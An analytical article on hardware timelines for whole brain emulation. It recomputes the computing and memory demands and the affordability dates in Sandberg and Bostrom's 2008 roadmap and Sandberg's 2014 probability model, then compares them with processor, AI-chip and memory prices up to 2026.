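# Hardware trends and timelines for whole brain emulation

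## The 2008 forecast: how much computing a brain needs and when it becomes affordable

Whole brain emulation (WBE) is a proposed way of copying a particular brain into software. Engineers would scan the brain in fine detail, turn the scan into a model that reproduces the brain's internal causal dynamics, and run the model on a computer. If the model were faithful enough, it would behave essentially like the original. People outside the field often call it "uploading". Nobody has done it with a human brain.

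In the technical report *Whole Brain Emulation: A Roadmap* (2008), Sandberg and Bostrom, both of the University of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, estimated how much processing power and memory a brain emulation would need at different levels of detail. They then extrapolated the falling price of computers to find the year in which each level would become affordable. Their dates concern hardware only, and a large enough computer may become affordable well before anyone has an emulation to run on it.

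The roadmap grew out of a workshop the institute held in Oxford on 26 and 27 May 2007. The Oxford Martin School's page *Workshop* (2007) described emulation as a formidable research problem, but one with a well-defined goal that might be achievable with extrapolations of existing technology. The invited experts worked in fields such as computational neuroscience, brain scanning, computing and neurobiology. They set aside consciousness, identity and ethics and discussed what researchers would have to build. Sandberg and Bostrom combined an earlier white paper with the participants' suggestions and called the result a first draft.

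### What counts as an emulation

The term "emulation" comes from computing, where a program can emulate an old machine by reproducing its low-level functions. Sandberg and Bostrom used "emulation" for a one-to-one model that has all the relevant properties of a system, and "simulation" for a model that has only some of them. A network with as many neurons as a human brain but random wiring is therefore a simulation.

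Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, kept the distinction and illustrated it with a language model trained on someone's diary. The model could imitate the writer's style and opinions. If asked about a childhood memory that isn't in the diary, it would probably invent one, because a diary contains far too little information to determine the state of the writer's brain. An emulation would retrieve the memory or report that there was none.

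Brains are noisy and probably chaotic, so a copy would soon diverge from the original. Sandberg and Bostrom therefore asked only that an emulation's behaviour stay within the range expected from the original under the same noise.

The 2008 forecast also assumes that emulation requires little understanding of how the brain as a whole produces thought. Researchers would need a database of the brain's parts and connections, together with the local rules by which each part changes from moment to moment. The larger behaviour should then emerge by itself. This hypothesis makes a hardware forecast possible because one can estimate the computing required by counting the parts and multiplying by the computation needed to update each one.

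### Why only computing had a trend to extrapolate

Emulation requires three capabilities. Scanning means preserving the brain chemically or by freezing, cutting it into pieces and imaging all of them at a resolution of a few nanometres. Interpretation means converting the images into a model by tracing each nerve fibre, finding the synapses (the junctions through which neurons signal to each other), identifying cell types and estimating how strongly and how quickly each component responds. Simulation means holding the finished model in memory and running it, along with a simulated body and environment.

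Sandberg and Bostrom sorted the technologies behind these capabilities by who was paying for them. Mass-market demand funded faster processors and larger memories, and the games industry funded much of the work on virtual bodies and environments. None of that funding depended on interest in brain emulation. Microscopy, image processing and computational neuroscience relied on research budgets and niche applications, so their funding was smaller and less steady. A few tasks, such as handling very large numbers of tissue blocks and reading a synapse's functional properties from its image, had almost no backers outside emulation itself. Sandberg and Bostrom judged these tasks the hardest to forecast because they had few researchers and little funding.

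Computing, by contrast, had decades of price records and an industry with strong reasons to continue the trend. The roadmap therefore includes tables with dates for memory and processing, but no comparable table for scanning or interpretation.

### Levels of detail and scale separation

How much computing a brain emulation needs depends on how much detail the model must include. The roadmap has eleven levels of emulation, which Sandberg and Bostrom adapted from a scheme that the neuroscientist John Fiala introduced at the workshop. Level 1 models whole functional modules, much as classical AI programs do. Level 3 represents populations of neurons by their average activity. Level 4, the spiking network, treats each neuron as a simple unit that fires pulses and gives each synapse a changing strength. Level 5, electrophysiology, divides each neuron into compartments with their own voltages,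 ion channels and currents. Level 6 adds the concentrations of metabolites and neurotransmitters, and level 7 adds proteins and gene expression. Levels 8 and 9 add the states and positions of protein complexes, level 10 models individual molecules, and level 11 includes quantum interactions.

A modeller can stop at one of these levels only if the brain has what physicists call scale separation, meaning that a simpler rule can replace the detail below some scale without changing what the system does. A computer has scale separation because one can emulate it bit by bit and ignore the currents in its transistors. A laser has it too, since equations can describe the growth and decay of its light modes without including individual atoms. Turbulent fluid does not, so predicting its large-scale motion requires computing the small eddies as well.

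Whether the brain resembles the computer or the fluid is an empirical question. Some evidence Sandberg and Bostrom cited suggests the fluid. Stimulating single neurons can influence an animal's sensory decisions, so small disturbances sometimes grow into differences in behaviour. There could still be a cut-off below the neuron if, for example, the chemistry inside a synapse reduces to a short rule for how signals change its strength. Sandberg and Bostrom accepted that whole brain emulation is infeasible if no such cut-off exists at any level. They proposed to look for one by emulating small neural circuits at several resolutions and comparing each version with the real tissue. Seventeen years later, Zanichelli and colleagues still listed which biological details matter among the field's central unsolved problems.

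The roadmap has no experimental answer, so it reports an informal poll of the workshop's attendees. Their consensus appeared to be that emulation would require something between level 4 and level 6. Two were more optimistic about coarser models. Two others thought that early emulations might need some elements from levels 8 and 9, even if later versions could drop them. Fiala thought that level 4 was the minimum for capturing what is specific to an individual brain, and that level 6 or finer was probably necessary to capture everything ion channels and chemical messengers contribute.

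This evidence is weak because the acknowledgements name only thirteen participants, several already known for their interest in emulation, and Sandberg and Bostrom published no tally of votes. It still determined which rows of the tables later readers quoted. For example, AI Impacts' *Brain performance in FLOPS*, a survey page from a research group that studies AI forecasting, singles out levels 4, 5 and 6 as the ones the participants found most plausible.

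### The demand: counting operations and bytes

Processing speed is measured in FLOPS, or floating-point operations per second. A floating-point operation is a single calculation, such as an addition or multiplication, on numbers stored in a form of scientific notation. Sandberg and Bostrom did not specify the numerical precision an emulation would need, but their figures for available computing power are based on Linpack, a benchmark that by convention uses 64-bit numbers.

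For the spiking-network level they started from 10¹¹ neurons and 10¹⁵ synapses. Synapses outnumber neurons ten thousand to one, so nearly all of the work lies in updating them. The model has to advance in steps of about a millisecond, because the exact timing of a pulse may carry information and because some synapses strengthen or weaken according to which of two pulses came first. That means 1,000 steps per second. At each step, the computer spends about 10 operations on each synapse:

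10¹⁵ synapses × 10 operations × 1,000 steps per second

The product is 10¹⁹ FLOPS. The roadmap mistakenly gives 10¹⁸, a tenth of that, and calculates its dates from the smaller number. Each synapse needs 4 bytes of memory to record which neurons it connects and another 4 for its current state, so 10¹⁵ synapses need 8 × 10¹⁵ bytes, or 8,000 terabytes.

An emulation at the electrophysiology level has 10¹⁵ compartments, roughly one for every synapse. Ion channels open in about a tenth of a millisecond, so the model needs 10,000 steps per second. Each compartment needs around 1,000 operations per step, which brings the total to 10²² FLOPS. The 1,000 is close to the published operation count for the Hodgkin–Huxley equations, the classic description of how ion channels produce a nerve impulse, which take about 1,200 operations per simulated millisecond. The simplest spiking models take about 5.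 Zanichelli and colleagues gave similar figures in 2025, with 4 to 40 operations per millisecond for a simple spiking neuron and from a few hundred to well over a thousand for Hodgkin–Huxley. However, they noted that two to five compartments per neuron may suffice in many situations, whereas the roadmap has about ten thousand.

The table shows the results for a human brain running at its natural speed. Each date is the first year $1 million would buy the necessary hardware. The commodity estimate extrapolates the price-performance of ordinary computers, and the supercomputer estimate extrapolates the growth of the fastest machines.

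| Level | Processing (FLOPS) | Memory (terabytes) | Memory affordable | Processing affordable, commodity estimate | Processing affordable, supercomputer estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3: neuron populations | 10¹⁵ | 50 | by 2008 | 2023 | 2008 |
| 4: spiking network | 10¹⁸ | 8,000 | 2019 | 2042 | 2019 |
| 5: electrophysiology | 10²² | 10,000 | 2019 | 2068 | 2033 |
| 6: metabolome | 10²⁵ | 10⁶ | 2029 | 2087 | 2044 |
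| 7: proteome | 10²⁶ | 10⁷ | 2034 | 2093 | 2048 |
| 10: single molecules | 10⁴³ | 3.1 × 10¹⁴ | 2069 | 2201 | 2111 |

Processing is the tighter constraint in almost every row. Level 5 needs only a quarter more memory than level 4 but ten thousand times the processing. An emulation running at a tenth of natural speed would need a tenth of the FLOPS, but it would still need all of its memory. Sandberg and Bostrom left the simulated body and surroundings out of these figures. They estimated that a convincing environment would need several hundred teraflops (a teraflops is 10¹² FLOPS), which is negligible beside 10¹⁸ FLOPS.

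The choice of level affects the estimates more than anything else in the table. From level 4 to level 6, the range the workshop converged on, the processing requirement grows by a factor of ten million and the commodity date moves 45 years later.

Estimates of the computing needed to match human performance, rather than to emulate a particular brain, have been lower. Bostrom (1998), in *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, had already used the same method to forecast artificial intelligence. He multiplied 10¹¹ neurons by 5,000 synapses each, 100 signals per second and 5 bits per signal to get about 10¹⁷ operations per second. Supercomputers would reach that speed in about 2015 if their power doubled every 12 months, or in 2024 if it doubled every 18. Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, written for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, thought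 it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ FLOPS is enough to perform tasks as well as a brain does, and gave less than a 10% chance that more than 10²¹ is needed. His figure does not show that the roadmap's demands are too high, because an emulation has to keep whatever makes one brain different from another, including a person's memories and habits. A machine that only has to match human performance can take any shortcut that works.

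### The supply: what a dollar buys

In Appendix B of the roadmap, Sandberg and Bostrom fitted curves to historical prices. Their main source was John C. McCallum's records of processors, memory and disks, which they adjusted to 2007 dollars. They expressed each trend as a decade time, the number of years a quantity takes to grow tenfold.

For ordinary computers, the longest records measure speed in MIPS, millions of instructions per second. MIPS per dollar had a decade time of 5.6 years. But brain models consist mostly of floating-point arithmetic, so the authors compared machines for which they had both measures and found that FLOPS had grown slightly more slowly than MIPS, roughly as MIPS to the power 0.88. Dividing 5.6 by 0.88 gives a decade time of 6.4 years for FLOPS per dollar. With a starting value of 2.33 million FLOPS (MFLOPS) per dollar in 2007, the commodity formula for a year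 *t* is:

MFLOPS per dollar = 2.33 × 10^(0.88 × (*t* − 2007) / 5.6)

The roadmap puts the demand at the spiking-network level at 10¹⁸ FLOPS, or 10¹² MFLOPS. To meet it on a budget of $1 million, each dollar must buy 10⁶ MFLOPS, about 429,000 times the 2007 value. That requires 5.63 tenfold increases in price-performance (the base-10 logarithm of 429,000). At 6.36 years per tenfold increase (the unrounded decade time), this takes 35.8 years, which puts the date late in 2042. Including the missing factor of ten in the demand would add another 6.36 years and move the date to 2049.

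Supercomputers had improved faster. In the Top500, a ranking of the world's most powerful machines, performance had grown tenfold every 3.7 years since 1993, because builders were using more processors as well as faster ones. Sandberg and Bostrom regarded the commodity trend as a lower bound because ordinary computers in 2008 made little use of parallel processing and their makers were not aiming for the most arithmetic per dollar. The supercomputer dates start from Roadrunner, a machine at Los Alamos National Laboratory that reached about 10¹⁵ FLOPS in 2008, and add 3.7 years for each further factor of ten. Three tenfold increases lead to 10¹⁸ FLOPS in 2019. The column containing these dates is headed $1 million, although Roadrunner cost about $100 million.

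Memory per dollar had a decade time of 4.8 years, between the two processing trends.

A larger budget brings every date forward. A project with $1 billion, which the authors compared to the Manhattan Project, can buy a thousand times as much hardware as one with $1 million. It can therefore afford the same hardware earlier, by however long prices take to fall a thousandfold. That is 19.1 years on the commodity estimate, 11.1 years on the supercomputer estimate and 14.4 years for memory.

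These forecasts all assume that the trends continue. On the commodity estimate, they would have to hold for 35 years to reach level 4 and 61 years to reach level 5. Bostrom himself wrote in 1998 that Moore's law, the steady doubling of computing power, was probably not useful for predicting more than about fifteen years ahead.

### "Before mid-century"

Sandberg and Bostrom's conclusion from these tables, which they called rough, was that full emulations of human brains should be possible "before mid-century" if electrophysiological models are enough. Four dates for level 5 are relevant to this claim.

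| Budget | Commodity estimate | Supercomputer estimate |
|---|---|---|
| $1 million | 2068 | 2033 |
| $1 billion | 2049 | 2022 |

On the supercomputer estimate, the conclusion holds by nearly two decades, even with the smaller budget. On the commodity estimate, it fails by 18 years at $1 million and holds by only one year at $1 billion, a negligible margin for a calculation done in orders of magnitude. The roadmap states the conclusion without mentioning the budget or the trend, so a reader who takes it as a summary of both columns will think the forecast firmer than it was.

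The dates depend just as much on whether modeling electrophysiology is enough. If spiking networks suffice, all four combinations of budget and trend give dates before 2050. If the model must also track metabolites (level 6), the supercomputer trend still gives 2044 for a $1 million project, but the commodity trend gives 2068 even for a $1 billion project.

Affordable hardware would not be enough to make emulation possible, and the tables give no date for scanning a human brain or for learning to read a neuron's behaviour from its image. Sandberg and Bostrom had some reason to use the hardware date as the date for emulation, because they thought that computing power, along with funding for large scanning facilities, was the factor most likely to hold emulation back. If they were right, the first human emulation could follow soon after the hardware became affordable, and animal emulations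 would come before it. A mouse brain has about 0.1% of the synapses of a human brain, so its hardware should become affordable 19 years earlier on the commodity estimate and 11 years earlier on the supercomputer estimate. For a macaque brain, which has 14%, the hardware should become affordable 5 and 3 years earlier, respectively.

The roadmap also considers the opposite order, in which scanning resolution, image interpretation or the neuron models mature last. Powerful computers would already be available by then, so researchers could move quickly from simple animals to humans, using relatively small machines. In that case, emulation would come later than the forecast hardware dates, by however long the remaining neuroscience took.

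## How uncertain the dates were: the 2008 appendices and the 2014 probability model

The roadmap's tables give a single year for each level of detail. In the appendices, Sandberg and Bostrom reported several growth rates for computing and more than one estimate of what emulating a brain requires. Using these alternatives moves the hardware dates by decades. The appendices also contain figures that contradict the main tables.

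### The growth rate

For the 5.6-year decade time in the commodity formula, Sandberg and Bostrom gave bounds of 3.5 and 8.7 years. If one keeps their figure of 10¹⁸ FLOPS for a spiking-network emulation (level 4) and a budget of $1 million, solving the formula for the date gives:

*t* = 2007 + 5.63 × *D* / 0.88

where *D* is the decade time. With *D* = 3.5 the wait is 22.4 years and the date is 2029. With *D* = 8.7 it is 55.7 years, which ends late in 2062. The 2042 in the main table therefore stands for a range from about 2029 to about 2063.

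Sandberg and Bostrom called these bounds a 95% confidence interval, but a few pages earlier they gave a much narrower one. Refitting the curve to random resamples of the price data put the decade time between 5.3 and 5.9 years, which would place level 4 between 2040 and 2044. The wide bounds come from separate fits to 20-year stretches of history, which gave decade times clustered around 3.5, 4.4 and 8.7 years, with the slowest growth in the 1970s and 1980s. A forecast running for decades should use the wide interval because it reflects how much the pace has varied, whereas the narrow one measures how well the data fix the average pace.

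They also had a direct measurement of floating-point performance per dollar, which rose tenfold every 7.7 years. This measurement was noisier than the MIPS record, and they did not use it for the dates. Using it would have moved the date for level 4 to 2050.

The next table applies the three MIPS decade times to the levels the workshop favoured, for a $1 million project.

| Level | *D* = 3.5 years | *D* = 5.6 years | *D* = 8.7 years |
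|---|---|---|---|
| 4: spiking network | 2029 | 2042 | 2062 |
| 5: electrophysiology | 2045 | 2068 | 2102 |
| 6: metabolome | 2057 | 2087 | 2131 |

Starting from 2042, the fastest growth brings the date forward by 13 years and the slowest delays it by 20. Moving to level 5 delays it by 26 years, and moving to level 6 by 45. On these figures, the choice of level moves the central date further than the choice of trend. But the two uncertainties compound, because each tenfold increase in demand adds more years when growth is slow. At level 5, the growth rate alone produces a spread of 57 years.

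### What a petaflops cost in 2008

The supercomputer estimate has a separate problem with its starting price. Its dates assume that $1 million bought 10¹⁵ FLOPS (a petaflops) in 2008, but Sandberg and Bostrom thought Roadrunner had cost $100 million. Contemporary reports support the higher price. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *New supercomputer is fastest of the fleet* (2008) also gave $100 million, and the U.S. Department of Energy's *Roadrunner Supercomputer Breaks the Petaflop Barrier* put all phases of the project at about $120 million.

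Appendix B has a formula that takes the price into account:

MFLOPS per dollar = 10.26 × 10^((*t* − 2008) / 3.7)

The 10.26 is Roadrunner's speed, 1.026 × 10⁹ MFLOPS, divided by $100 million. Sandberg and Bostrom did not use this formula for the dates in their table. Using it would move the Level 4 date from 2019 to 2026. Level 4 needs 10⁶ MFLOPS per dollar, about 97,500 times the 2008 value. That is 4.99 tenfold increases, which take 18.5 years at 3.7 years each.

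The other dates in the column also move 7.4 years later, the time prices take to fall a hundredfold. Level 5 moves from 2033 to 2041, still before mid-century. Level 6 moves from 2044 to 2052, so a $1 million project that had to model metabolites would now miss the roadmap's "before mid-century" timeframe on both trends.

Small disagreements about the machine's price or speed barely change the date. A price of $120 million adds about four months. Sandberg and Bostrom credited Roadrunner with 1.7 petaflops in a footnote, whereas TOP500 (2008) recorded 1.026 petaflops measured and 1.376 at theoretical peak. Even the higher figure would change the date by less than a year.

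The growth rate in the formula is a more serious weakness. The 3.7-year figure describes growth in the total speed of the machines in the Top500 ranking, which has no price data, but Sandberg and Bostrom applied it to speed per dollar. If builders reached higher speeds partly by spending more, speed per dollar grew more slowly and 2026 is too early. Sandberg and Bostrom acknowledged that the price-performance of supercomputers at any given time was uncertain by at least a factor of ten. In their examples, a gigaflops (10⁹ FLOPS) cost $48 on a small home-built cluster, about half of Roadrunner's price, and more than $496 on a Sun mainframe.

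They also described a method that does not extrapolate prices. A well-funded research project could expect to use a machine as fast as the 500th in the ranking, for around $10 million. Such a machine ran at about 9 × 10¹² FLOPS in 2008 (the printed formula has 9 × 10⁶, evidently in MFLOPS). If the speed at that rank grew tenfold every 3.92 years, it would reach 10¹⁸ FLOPS late in 2027.

### Two figures for the same brain model

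Appendix A lists estimates of the brain's computing capacity, most of them by other researchers. In its last row, Sandberg and Bostrom described 10¹¹ neurons with 10⁴ compartments each, running the Hodgkin–Huxley equations. This is essentially level 5, for which the main table gives 10²² FLOPS, but the appendix gives 1.2 × 10¹⁸, lower by a factor of more than 8,000.

The row cites Izhikevich (2004), in *Which Model to Use for Cortical Spiking Neurons?*, who compared the computing costs of eleven neuron models. He counted 120 operations to advance the Hodgkin–Huxley equations by a tenth of a millisecond, or 1,200 operations per millisecond of simulated time. In the appendix, Sandberg and Bostrom treated the 1,200 as a cost per second, which made their total a thousand times too low. In the main table they labelled the cost correctly, as about 1,000 operations per millisecond, but multiplied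 it by 10,000 time steps per second. A second has only 1,000 milliseconds, so that total is about ten times too high. The consistent calculation is:

10¹⁵ compartments × 1,200 operations per millisecond × 1,000 milliseconds per second = 1.2 × 10²¹ FLOPS

Sandberg later used the figure correctly in *Energetics of the brain and AI* (2016), as 1.2 million operations per compartment for each second of simulation.

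Sandberg and Bostrom described a 2006 simulation that offers a rough check. It had 22 million six-compartment neurons and 11 billion synapses, and it took 5,942 seconds to produce one second of activity on hardware rated at 11.5 teraflops. Running it in real time would have taken about 6 million FLOPS per synapse. For 10¹⁵ synapses, that comes to 6 × 10²¹ FLOPS, which is between the corrected figure and the one in the main table. This probably overstates the arithmetic actually performed, since processors rarely sustain their rated speed.

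The demand at level 4 is also missing a factor of ten. The next table corrects both demands and uses Roadrunner's actual price for the supercomputer dates. The budget is still $1 million.

| Level | Demand in the roadmap (FLOPS) | Commodity / supercomputer date in the roadmap | Recalculated demand (FLOPS) | Recalculated commodity / supercomputer date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4: spiking network | 10¹⁸ | 2042 / 2019 | 10¹⁹ | 2049 / 2030 |
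| 5: electrophysiology | 10²² | 2068 / 2033 | 1.2 × 10²¹ | 2062 / 2037 |

The two errors went in opposite directions, so together they exaggerated the difference between the levels. With both corrected, electrophysiology needs about 120 times as much computing as a spiking network, rather than 10,000 times, and the gap between the commodity dates shrinks from 26 years to 13, which is less than the effect of the uncertain growth rate. The choice of level still matters greatly if level 6 is included. The estimated demand at level 6 may also be too high, because Sandberg and Bostrom multiplied the same 1,000 operations by the same 10,000 steps, but they cited no operation count for metabolites that would settle the question.

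A neuron model that needs less computation could narrow the gap further. Izhikevich had developed one that takes 13 operations per millisecond and, with suitable parameters, reproduces the firing patterns of all known types of cortical neuron. Whether it would also reproduce the behavior of a particular neuron in a particular brain depends on scale separation, which operation counts don't measure.

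### What could have ended the trends

The semiconductor industry's roadmap, which Sandberg and Bostrom consulted, contained fairly confident projections only up to 2016 and listed the research needed for progress to continue to 2022.

They regarded heat as the main physical obstacle after that. They cited a 2004 study by Erik DeBenedictis, who expected existing technology to level off somewhere between 10¹⁸ and 10²¹ FLOPS for the largest machines. The upper end is below the 10²² in their main table and slightly below the corrected 1.2 × 10²¹. DeBenedictis also thought a dollar a year could eventually pay for 5 to 8 teraflops, including electricity. At that rate, $1 million a year would pay for a spiking network at 10¹⁸ FLOPS, but the corrected electrophysiology model would cost $150 million to $240 million a year. Reversible logic might get around the heat limit because it avoids erasing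 information and so can release less heat, but the best implementations at the time still dissipated a hundred times the theoretical minimum.

The amount of RAM a dollar bought grew tenfold every 4.8 years, but memory access speed took 18.9 years to improve as much. At these rates, by the time memory becomes ten times faster, a fixed budget will buy nearly 9,000 times as much of it. This matters for emulation because the computer must update most of the stored state at every time step. Sandberg and Bostrom suggested dividing the work among many processors, each with its own memory, though the processors then have to exchange signals. By 2025, Zanichelli and colleagues considered memory capacity and the connections between processors, rather than raw processing power, the main hardware bottlenecks for simulating mammalian brains.

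Sandberg and Bostrom thought the growth was more likely to end for economic reasons than physical ones. Demand might weaken, factories might become too expensive, or more efficient software might remove the reason to keep buying new machines. Consumers might also prefer low power consumption to speed.

The 2008 appendices still gave reasons to expect the trends to continue for some time. Computing had already kept improving through the moves from vacuum tubes to transistors and then to integrated circuits, and large companies had strong reasons to fund the next change. Only about 15% of humanity owned a computer, so the market could grow. Greater production could lower prices even if individual processors stopped improving, and emulation suits parallel machines because many neurons can be updated at once. Graphics processors built for games might also speed up progress. In 2008 people were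 debating whether they already delivered a gigaflops for about $0.20. If they did, and if emulation software could use them efficiently, the commodity dates would come about 21 years earlier. These arguments make a sudden stop less likely, but they do not show that growth would continue at the same rate for 35 or 60 years.

### Sandberg's probability model

Sandberg's *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development* (2014) added scanning and neuroscience to the hardware forecast and replaced the single dates with a probability distribution. The model draws a random value for each uncertain input and calculates the outcome, repeating the process to generate 100,000 scenarios.

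Each run first draws the required level of detail for an emulation from a distribution centred near detailed electrophysiology, with a spread of about one level. Sandberg based this distribution on the opinions of the 2007 workshop. He took the computing demand for each level from the roadmap, so the roadmap's arithmetic errors presumably carried over. The run then draws a budget between $1 million and $1 billion, with each tenfold range equally likely.

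For the hardware curve, Sandberg resampled a historical dataset compiled by Koh and Magee in 2006 and fitted an S-shaped curve to each resample, so that computing per dollar grows quickly at first and eventually levels off. The hardware date is the year when the curve, multiplied by the budget, reaches the demand. The curves diverge widely in the long run. For 2100, the 90% interval runs from 1.3 × 10⁹ to 3.0 × 10⁴⁶ MIPS per dollar, a range of 37 orders of magnitude.

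The other two technologies are brain-scale scanning and turning the scan into a working model. Sandberg assumed that serious research on scanning would start at a random point in the following 30 years. Scanning would then take about a decade, with a standard deviation of 10 years, by analogy with the Human Genome Project. He used a much broader distribution for the time needed to turn the scan into a working model, with a standard deviation of 30 years, because there was no comparable project to base an estimate on. Emulation would arrive once all three technologies were ready.

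Suppose that in one run the hardware becomes affordable in 2050, research starts in 2025, scanning takes 12 years, and neuroscience takes 40. Scanning is ready in 2037 and neuroscience in 2065, so emulation arrives in 2065, fifteen years after the hardware.

Half of the successful runs reached emulation before 2064, a quarter before 2053 and three quarters before 2080. Only 2.4% did so before 2040. These figures exclude the 20% of runs in which computing never became cheap enough. If those runs are included, the probability of emulation is 40% by 2064 and 60% by 2080. Sandberg also assumed that scan interpretation is solvable, because he saw no way to estimate the probability that it is not.

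Hardware was the last technology to arrive in 56% of runs, neuroscience in 35% and scanning in 8%. Sandberg warned that these shares depend heavily on the model, which he described as largely a combination of his own guesses, to be taken "with a great deal of salt". Running 100,000 scenarios shows precisely what those guesses imply, but it adds no evidence about how long the neuroscience will take.

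The model's units are also unclear. Sandberg wrote that emulation is unlikely to be feasible if it needs more than 10²⁷ MIPS (millions of instructions per second), which he equated roughly with modelling proteins. The roadmap's estimate for that level is 10²⁶ FLOPS. "MIPS" may simply be a labelling mistake, but if the program really compared FLOPS with MIPS, its runs overstated the computing required by a factor of about a million, and their hardware dates are too late.

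### Why a different hardware curve changes the answer

Sandberg repeated the exercise with historical data from the economist William Nordhaus, which earlier versions of the paper had used, and with a pure exponential instead of the S-curve.

| Hardware assumption | 25% of successful runs by | 50% by | 75% by | Never enough computing | Hardware arrives last |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| S-curve, Koh and Magee data | 2053 | 2064 | 2080 | 20% | 56% |
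| S-curve, Nordhaus data | 2047 | 2059 | 2074 | 51% | 32% |
| Pure exponential | 2101 | 2115 | 2129 | none | nearly always |

Nordhaus's data give a median five years earlier, but that median leaves out the more than half of runs that never succeed. Those runs tend to have high computing demands, so the median reflects the easier and earlier cases. Counting every run, the probability of emulation by 2074 is only about 37%, lower than the Koh and Magee data give for 2064.

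The exponential gives much later dates than the S-curve, even though it has no ceiling. It fits one growth rate to the whole historical record, so it follows the slower long-term average and misses the acceleration after 2000. The S-curve can follow that acceleration and level off later. In many runs, it reaches the computing power required for emulation while growth is still fast, before the ceiling matters.

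The economist Robin Hanson, who had attended the 2007 workshop, objected to the ceiling on his blog Overcoming Bias when the median was still 2059. He accepted that physical limits exist and that progress may slow, but found it very implausible that the cost of computing would approach a permanent floor by about 2040, far above the cost of running a biological brain, and that budgets would never grow. A commenter replied that using proteins may always be cheaper than computing their behaviour in detail, even if electronic devices can do equivalent work in some other way. That reply supports a floor for very detailed emulation, but it does not explain why costs would reach it so soon.

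Another comment on Overcoming Bias, evidently from Sandberg, reported an attempt to use several exponentials joined end to end. If the curve may bend at a future date, no data constrain which way it bends. The pure exponential in the later version of the paper avoids this problem and removes the floor, but it also removes the recent acceleration, so it does not isolate the floor's effect.

### What happens if neuroscience comes last

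The order in which the technologies arrive determines how suddenly emulation would appear. If hardware comes last, emulations of small animals would give plenty of warning. If neuroscience comes last, Sandberg expected that a breakthrough could follow a long period of no apparent progress.

Computing would have kept getting cheaper during the wait, by a factor of about 1,400 over twenty years at the roadmap's commodity rate. If $1 million would have paid for one emulation at the start of the wait, it would pay for about 1,400 copies at the end. A project could instead run fewer copies faster than real time, as far as the work can be divided among processors.

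Sandberg called this overshoot and measured it as the number of emulations that $1 million could run when emulation first became possible. If hardware is the last requirement to be met, the number is between 0.001 and 1, because the project can only just afford one emulation on a budget of up to $1 billion. If scanning or neuroscience is last, the most common results are below 1,000, but a quarter of cases reach several billion. The most extreme cases combine an unexpectedly simple brain with a very late breakthrough, and Sandberg was unsure how much weight to give them.

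Electricity could limit the number of copies. When Sandberg extrapolated the energy efficiency of computers, most scenarios needed far more power per emulation than a brain uses, and a few needed more than the world's electricity production in 2010. The constraint was tightest for early emulations that had only just become affordable. The arrival dates do not include energy costs, so they may be too early in the runs where hardware is the last requirement to be met.

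## What processors, memory and brain simulations have done since 2008

The 2008 formulas give a value for every year, so one can compare them with eighteen years of real hardware. The price of computing has stayed close to the cautious commodity estimate and far from the supercomputer estimate. Memory has fallen behind its forecast by a factor of thousands.

### The forecasts for 2026 and the outcome

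| Quantity | 2008 trend, extended to 2026 | Latest figure | Latest figure relative to trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing per dollar, commodity estimate | 2.3 gigaflops | about 3 gigaflops | 1.3 times |
| Computing per dollar, supercomputer estimate | 750 gigaflops | about 3 gigaflops | 1/250 |
| Speed of the fastest machine | 75 exaflops | 2.2 exaflops | 1/34 |
| Working memory per dollar | 230 gigabytes | about 0.04 gigabytes | 1/6,000 |

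An exaflops is 10¹⁸ FLOPS. The latest computing figures are 64-bit Linpack results. The memory forecast starts from the roadmap's claim that $1 million would buy 8,000 terabytes in 2019 and increases that amount tenfold every 4.8 years. The forecasts are in 2007 dollars, while the latest figures are in current dollars. Adjusting for inflation would raise the latest per-dollar figures by roughly 60%, too little to change the overall comparison.

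The fastest machine in the TOP500 (2026) list of 16 November is LineShine, a supercomputer in Shenzhen, China, that reached 2.198 exaflops. Since Roadrunner in 2008, the top speed has grown tenfold about every 5.4 years, compared with every 3.7 years in the roadmap. On the roadmap's trend, a machine as fast as LineShine would have appeared in 2020. Only 27 systems in the November list are new, the lowest number on record.

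TOP500 lists El Capitan, the American machine in second place, at 1.8 exaflops. Zanichelli and colleagues gave $600 million as a typical price for a leading supercomputer. At that price, El Capitan would provide 3 gigaflops per dollar. At half or twice that price, it would still be near the commodity forecast and at least a hundred times below the supercomputer forecast.

AI chips have improved at a similar pace. Epoch AI (2026), a research organisation that tracks computing trends, found that their performance per dollar has grown by 49% a year since 2023, or tenfold every 5.8 years. The 90% interval of 4.5 to 7.5 years includes the roadmap's commodity rate of 6.4 years but not the supercomputer rate of 3.7. To compare chips that use different number formats, Epoch AI multiplied each chip's peak operations per second by the number of bits in each operand. Performance per dollar barely grew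 before mid-2024, but roughly doubled each year as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell generation.

The supercomputer ranking omits most of the clusters that companies build for AI. Epoch AI estimates that the largest known one, Colossus 2 in Memphis, has computing capacity equivalent to 1.5 million Nvidia H100 chips. Zanichelli and colleagues put 100,000 H100s at over 100 exaflops in 16-bit arithmetic, so the site's theoretical peak is around 1.5 × 10²¹ FLOPS. That is slightly more than the recalculated demand for an electrophysiological emulation (level 5), but it is a peak rate at low precision, and the site cost billions of dollars.

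### What $1 million buys

Precision greatly affects these comparisons. Circuits for 16-bit numbers are smaller than those for 64-bit numbers, and AI needs little precision, so chip makers have put most of their effort into fast low-precision arithmetic. Nvidia's current system, the Vera Rubin NVL72, is a rack of 72 AI processors that costs about $7.8 million to build, according to Tom's Hardware's *Vera Rubin*. Wccftech listed its peak speeds as 9.36 petaflops in general 32-bit arithmetic, 28.8 petaflops in 32-bit matrix multiplication and 288 petaflops at 16 bits.

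The next table compares these speeds with the 10¹⁸ FLOPS and 8,000 terabytes that the roadmap gives for a spiking network (level 4). The figures for Vera Rubin are somewhat optimistic because they use the cost of building a rack, which is less than buyers pay.

| Resource | What $1 million buys | Requirement divided by purchase |
|---|---|---|
| 64-bit, measured on El Capitan | 3.0 × 10¹⁵ FLOPS | 330 |
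| 32-bit, Vera Rubin peak | 1.2 × 10¹⁵ FLOPS | 830 |
| 32-bit matrix multiplication, Vera Rubin peak | 3.7 × 10¹⁵ FLOPS | 270 |
| 16-bit, Vera Rubin peak | 3.7 × 10¹⁶ FLOPS | 27 |
| Memory alone, at Vera Rubin's cost | 38 terabytes | 210 |

With the missing factor of ten restored to the demand, every processing shortfall is ten times larger.

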